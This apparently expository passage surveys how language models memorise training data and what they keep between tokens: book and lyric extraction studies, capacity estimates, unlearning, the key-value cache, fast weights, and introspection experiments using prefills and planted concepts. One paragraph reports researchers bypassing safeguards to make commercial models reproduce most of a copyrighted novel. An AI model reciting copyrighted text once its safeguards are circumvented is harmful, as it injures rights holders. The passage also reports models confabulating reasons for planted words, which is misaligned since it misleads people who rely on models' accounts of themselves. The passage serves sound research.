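In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had looked for copies of training images in an early version of Stable Diffusion. They concentrated on the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data, and found that the model could generate near-copies of 109 of them, or about 0.03%. The rate is presumably much lower for images that appear only once. The study shows that a model of this kind can contain photographs, but suggests that it contains very few. The High Court's finding could therefore be right for nearly all of Getty's pictures and still be wrong for some widely reproduced ones.

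The proportion can be much higher for books. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measured the share of each book for which a model, given 50 tokens of the text, would produce the next 50 correctly at least half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024), the figure was 42% for the first *Harry Potter* book but only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. An earlier Llama model of similar size reached about 4% on *Harry Potter*. Most of the books they tested were closer to *Sandman Slim*, so finding that a model memorised one book is little evidence that it memorised another.

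The standard they used is strict, because a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average to get 50 tokens right half the time. Suppose that a lyric has 400 tokens, or eight stretches of 50, and that the model recites each stretch perfectly half the time. It will recite the whole lyric perfectly only about once in 256 attempts, because a chatbot normally chooses each token partly at random. If it always chose the most probable token, it might get every word right. GEMA had argued in Munich that the models held the lyrics unaltered and that random choice had introduced the mistakes. OpenAI denied that its technology had a separate step of this kind. The calculation shows that GEMA's explanation is possible, but the model would make similar mistakes if its record of the lyrics had gaps that it filled with typical words.

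*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extended the research to commercial models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening of *Harry Potter* when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Counting long passages that matched nearly word for word, the researchers recovered about 77% of the book from Gemini, 70% from Grok, 96% from Claude and 4% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue.

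These percentages are lower bounds on what the models contain. GPT-4.1's refusal shows that its safeguards worked better, but it may have memorised as much of the book as the others. The figures also don't rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers adjusted the settings for each model to recover as much as possible. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

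### Room for some works but not for all

Researchers can measure how much a language model can store, which they couldn't do for the brain in the dispute over mental pictures. Morris and colleagues measured this with random strings. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and counted how many facts the models could later give. They found about 2 bits per weight if each fact had appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it had appeared 100 times. The two methods count different things, since a model can use capacity on wording that doesn't help it answer questions.

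Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. The table uses 2 bits per word for the training text, a low estimate, and 10 bits per word for novels, a high one, so that neither result depends on a favourable guess.

| | At 2 bits per weight | At 3.6 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 17.5 gigabytes | 31.5 gigabytes |
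| Largest share of the training text it could hold | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Novels of 77,000 words that would fit | about 180,000 | about 330,000 |

The model has room for no more than about a hundredth of its training text, but a novel the length of the first *Harry Potter* book would take up less than 1/100,000 of its capacity. OpenAI's description of a model that mostly learns general patterns and GEMA's description of one that recites lyrics can both be true of the same weights, because the average amount stored across the whole training set is almost no guide to whether a particular song is stored.

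GEMA told the Munich court that memorisation affects at least 1% of training data, which is close to the limit in the table. But a model could have memorised more than 1%, because a passage that appears a thousand times in the training text takes up room in the weights only once but counts a thousand times towards the percentage. Repetition also gives training more chances to reduce the error on the same words, which is probably why famous lyrics and novels are easier to recover than obscure ones.

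The limit is even tighter for images. The main network in early versions of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights, and its developers trained it on roughly two billion pictures. Even if all 16 bits of every weight stored pictures, each picture would get only 7 bits, which can distinguish 128 pictures but can't reproduce one. But the 109 near-copies that Carlini and colleagues found would take about 5.5 megabytes at 50 kilobytes each, or 0.3% of the space the weights occupy.

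### Taking recitation out of the weights

OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody yet knows how to make a model unlearn a particular text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire tried to remove recitation in general. They reasoned that a mechanism many texts rely on, such as one for grammar, should matter a good deal on average, while one that serves a single memorised passage should matter greatly for that passage and hardly at all for the rest. So they split some of a language model's tables of weights into components, ranked them by how much a slight change to the weights in each direction would raise the model's average error, and removed the lowest-ranked components.

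The edited model could recite only about 3% of the passages it had previously recited word for word, but its scores on tests of logical reasoning stayed close to the original, and it could still answer questions from a text in its prompt. Its scores on arithmetic and on recalling facts without such a text fell to between 66% and 86% of their original level. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these abilities, like recitation, depend on narrowly used parts of the weights. For example, a model may remember some sums rather than calculate them.

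The result is good evidence that verbatim recitation depends on parts of the weights that logical reasoning mostly doesn't need. As with edits to single facts, it is weaker evidence that the passages are gone. It also doesn't show that each passage has its own location in the weights. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine particular songs in its models. To comply by editing, OpenAI would have to find the components those songs depend on and remove them without damaging other songs, which is much harder than making a model worse at reciting in general.

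## What a language model keeps from one word to the next

A language model computes new activations for every word but keeps some from earlier words, so it is misleading to conclude, as people sometimes do, that it starts afresh each time. The model could also recompute the kept activations from the text.

### One token at a time

After each forward pass, the software picks the next token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is finished.

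Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so adding a token doesn't change what the model has computed for the tokens before it. Later positions use only an earlier position's keys and values in each layer. The software stores these in the key-value cache and then computes activations only for the newest token. Reading 1,000 tokens one at a time takes computation at 1,000 positions with a cache, and at 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 positions without one.

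For every token, Llama 3.1 70B caches eight keys and eight values in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify one. The cache is therefore about 150,000 times as large as the text, but it contains no additional information, because anyone with the text and the weights could compute it again. The recomputed values may differ slightly if the computer rounds differently, which occasionally changes the next token. If the text is the cue and the weights are the general knowledge, the cache counts as 0 bits in the accounting test.

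A model normally reuses its earlier computations at each word, though it could start afresh and give the same answer. Once it has read "Space Needle" and added attributes of the tower at the end of the name, it can use them a hundred tokens later without working them out again. The cached lists do nothing until then, like an item that people may hold in the connections between their nerve cells rather than in steady firing.

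### What later words can't reach

Each layer computes its keys and values before it adds its output to the running sum. The last layer's output therefore never enters the cache and can affect later words only through the choice of token. If a model with 32 layers first computes "Texas" in layer 30, later positions can access this only in layers 31 and 32, which leaves few layers to use it. But if the model writes the word "Texas", the next run can use it from the first layer. This is one reason models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps.

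The model also loses most of its information about the tokens that weren't picked. Suppose it gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, and the software picks "green". The next run receives the embedding for "green" but not the probabilities. Some sign of "blue" may remain in the cached keys and values, and someone could recover the probabilities by running the model on the earlier text again. But the choice of "green" adds log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.3 bits, of information that was in neither the weights nor the earlier text, and from then on only the text records it.

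In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a language model plays the person who thinks of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. If it had settled on one object at the start, it should name the same one every time.

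### When a cache becomes a table of weights

The division between weights and activations depends partly on how a network does its calculations. Ordinary attention turns the matches between a query and the keys into shares that add up to 1, a step called the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show what happens without it. The output for a query q is then each past value multiplied by its key's match with the query, all added up:

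v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = Wq.

Here vkᵀ is a table in which each row is the key multiplied by one number from the value. The model can add these tables together before it knows the query. For two pairs and the query (2, 1), the calculation goes as follows:

| Pair | Key | Value | Rows of the table vkᵀ | Match with the query | Value times match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | (4, 2) |
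| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) and (3, 3) | 3 | (0, 9) |
| Sum | | | (2, 0) and (4, 3) | | (4, 11) |

Applying the summed table W to the query gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11, matching the last column. The model can now discard both pairs. W has four numbers however many pairs go into it, while a cache would grow by four numbers with every pair. A model that uses softmax can't replace the pairs with a summed table, because it has to transform each match before adding up the results. Cubing prevents this in Hintzman's memory model for the same reason.

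The table W is a set of activations in that the network computes it from the present text, and a different text would give a different table. But the network uses W like weights, multiplying each new query by it. Schlag and colleagues call such a table "fast weights", in contrast to the slow weights fixed in training. In 1991, before transformers existed, Schmidhuber described a slow network that learns to program the weights of a fast one. Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention without the softmax does the same thing, apart from a step that rescales the output.

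A table of fixed size can hold only so much. If the query is the first key, (1, 0), the table above returns (2, 4) instead of the first value, (2, 1), because the two keys overlap. Keys with d numbers can include at most d that don't overlap at all, so a longer text must cause errors of this kind. Schlag and colleagues therefore let the network correct its table as it reads. For a new pair, it first looks up what the table returns for the key, and then adds only a fraction β of the difference:

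W(new) = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

Suppose the text now links the key (1, 0) with the value (5, 0), and β is 1. The table returns (2, 4), which differs from the new value by (3, −4), so the rows become (5, 0) and (0, 3). The key (1, 0) now gives (5, 0). For a key of length 1, this is the same simple edit that made the model place the Space Needle in Paris, except that here the network makes the change by itself while reading. As in that example, the edit also affects overlapping keys, so the output for (1, 1) changes from (2, 7) to (5, 3).

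In two models released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, three out of four layers update a table with a version of this rule, and the rest use ordinary attention with a cache. Titans, a design from researchers at Google, goes further by continuing to train one part of the network while the model is in use, changing that part's weights more when the text is surprising. Like a cache, these tables contain no information beyond what is in the text and the original weights, but they can lose the exact wording, which may be why the designers kept some ordinary attention.

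The conversion also works in the other direction. Training changes a simple layer's table by adding an error signal times an input, over and over. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to rewrite a trained layer as attention, without the softmax, over everything it saw in training. For a new input x, the layer's output is

W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + …,

where W₀ is the table before training, each xᵢ is a training input and each eᵢ is the error signal that went with it. A layer that kept only its final weights and a layer that kept every training input would give identical answers. The accounting test would give them the same score too.

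### Preparing for words still to come

Researchers can often predict several upcoming tokens from a language model's activations at one position. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes features for use in predicting later tokens, even though they don't help predict the next one. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

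Ordinary training allows pre-caching because it uses errors at later positions to adjust how the model computes activations at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence, so that training improved each position's activations only for that position's own prediction. The resulting models, which they call myopic, can still read earlier activations, but training does not shape those activations to help later predictions.

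They first tested this on an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. At each position the network receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers if it is on. A network with two layers can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and keep it. When the switch was on 30% of the time, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. They also found sin(10x) in the ordinary network's activations at the position of x, where it had no immediate use.

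The difference was much smaller for ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier activations at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of reading them. At that size, breadcrumbs explain most of what happens. The gap widened with size among models of up to 2.8 billion weights, but the researchers had only retrained those models for a while, on short passages of 64 tokens, and today's leading models are far larger.

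*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that the features in Google's Gemma 2 that owed most to pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. This is further evidence that breadcrumbs explain why future tokens are predictable. It doesn't show that pre-caching is rare, because a prepared feature could help with a calculation without revealing any particular word. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the results depended on the task. Models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also carried a good deal of information about later steps.

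Rhyming is a clearer example of planning. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and the line it wrote ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". So as it wrote the words leading up to the rhyme, the model had to draw on activations it had kept from the line break.

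### Did the model mean to say that?

If a model keeps something like a plan, it might be able to use it to tell whether it meant to write a particular word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The basic experiment had three steps:

1. The model reads a sentence and the user asks which word comes to mind.
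2. The researcher writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". This is called a prefill.
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models typically answer that it was an accident. This doesn't show that they remember what they were about to say, because any reader of the conversation could see that "bread" doesn't fit. Lindsey therefore repeated the experiment, but added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

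The visible text was the same with and without the added direction, so the text alone can't explain the different answers. Lindsey used 50 random combinations of sentence and word, and compared the results with trials in which he added nothing or the direction for some other word. Adding the matching direction reduced how often the model called the word an accident, most strongly in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 and less in many of the other models. The effect was greatest slightly past the middle of the network. Adding the direction only after the prefill, while the model read the user's question, didn't have a similar effect. (A frequently quoted success rate of about 20% comes from a different test, in which these two models had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had planted.)

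Lindsey thinks the model compares the word with its earlier prediction, which in this setting amounts to an intention. But the added direction may instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread. The model would then judge the word appropriate without consulting any intention, just as it would if the sentence had mentioned a bakery. Lindsey did check that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, so it probably had not mistaken the sentence for another one. It could still have misjudged what the sentence was about. He accepts that there is a range of possibilities between judging from the raw words and remembering an intention.

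### Clues in the text and states in the cache

Later work suggests that models rely heavily on the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected harmless questions that a model answered consistently, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text in the model's name and asked whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions, depending on where the text was, and never misidentified its own words as inserted. With stronger prompting, it detected up to 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

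Opus 4.5 was more likely to identify inserted text when its style differed from the model's own. When the text expressed an unfamiliar preference, the model mainly returned to its usual answer, often without noticing that anyone had inserted text. In another comparison, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for disowning the messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of the successful programming work it had done itself.

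Inserting different text also changes the cache, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the text from that of the cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the cache alone. They used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a fixed opening exchange. While the model computed the cache for this exchange, they added the direction for a concept such as death or music. They then removed the direction and asked the model whether anyone had planted a concept. The probability of a yes answer was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had planted nothing. When they also gave the model a document explaining how a cache might carry such information, the probability was 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one.

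The researchers also asked which of nine concepts they had planted, which takes 3.17 bits to specify. With the document in the prompt, activations near the end of the network revealed 1.05 of these bits. The wording was the same for every concept, so the information must have come from the cache. A cache normally contains no information beyond what the text and weights determine, but this one did because the researchers had altered it.

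It is harder for a model to turn information in its cache into a reliable answer. Planting a concept in the Qwen model also changed its answers to some confusing factual questions, in several cases more than it changed its answers about the concept. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify what it was, and tended to guess common, concrete concepts. *Introspection or entropy* attributes the shifts between "yes" and "no" in 14 models to how confident each model was in its answer before anyone planted a concept.

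Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation. He compared their answers with those from unaltered runs, from runs with random changes of similar impact, and from an observer who saw only the text. None of the models did better than chance, although their activations contained the information they needed. These results don't directly contradict Lindsey's, since Ferrara didn't use Lindsey's prefilled-word test or test Claude. They do show that a network can contain a state it can't report.

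In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs that models respond differently to their own text even when they aren't asked about it. Each of five models was more certain about the next token when continuing its own replies than when continuing another model's replies to the same questions. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token in models with around 70 billion weights, but almost absent in models with 2 billion weights and in a model that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. When a question left the topic open, trained assistants had largely settled on one before writing the first word, and they were less certain how to continue if their reply was started for them on another topic.

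In G. and Lindsey's experiments, models could also identify prefilled replies, but through a different mechanism, which became active only just before the answer. This makes it less likely that a model simply retrieves a result it computed when the foreign word appeared. It may reconstruct the result when asked, partly from cached activations, much as Anna pictures her breakfast table only when her colleague mentions it.

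### Which part could be a subject?

Some philosophers ask what, if anything, in a language model could have beliefs or experiences. The weights are one candidate, because they last from one conversation to the next and explain why the model is disposed to answer as it does. But the same weights produce many conversations at once, including arguments for a position in one and against it in another, and ordinary conversations don't change them. O'Brien and Opie's theory ties experience to patterns of activation, so on that theory the weights alone couldn't have experiences.

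A single forward pass is another candidate, because the activations exist together only while the model is running. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch takes seriously the possibility of brief flickers of experience during processing. He thinks users are under an illusion when they feel that one companion stays with them through a conversation, since successive steps may run on different machines in different places. However, a single pass seems less self-contained than this suggests because of the cache. If a model prepares a rhyme at the end of one line and uses it several words later, the process spans several passes.

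In the abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the thing users talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the model or the hardware. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning roughly that its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires, whether or not it is conscious. This fits how people use chatbots. What a user says early in a conversation affects later answers there and usually nowhere else, and moving the conversation to another machine makes no noticeable difference.

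The stored cache can't be what holds an LLM interlocutor together, because software can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text. The text and the weights together could be, but then someone could copy the text and continue it in two ways, producing two interlocutors with the same past. Prefills cause another difficulty because they can add words to the text that the model didn't generate. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects instead that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out what, if anything, it is like to be an LLM interlocutor.

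Shanahan thinks of the model as playing characters, and it can play many at once. In twenty questions, for instance, the model's replies fit many different objects until the last answer names one. On this view, it may be a mistake to look for a single subject behind the conversation. G. and Lindsey's results count somewhat against applying this view to trained assistants, which often settle on a topic in advance and are most certain when continuing text in their default character. However, a model that strongly prefers one character could still be role-playing, and being certain about the next word doesn't make it a subject.

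Models with fast weights make it harder to distinguish the candidates for the subject. Such a model has slow weights that all conversations share and a table that belongs to one conversation and changes during it. Anyone who thinks the subject must be whatever holds the lasting dispositions would then have to say how long those dispositions need to last.
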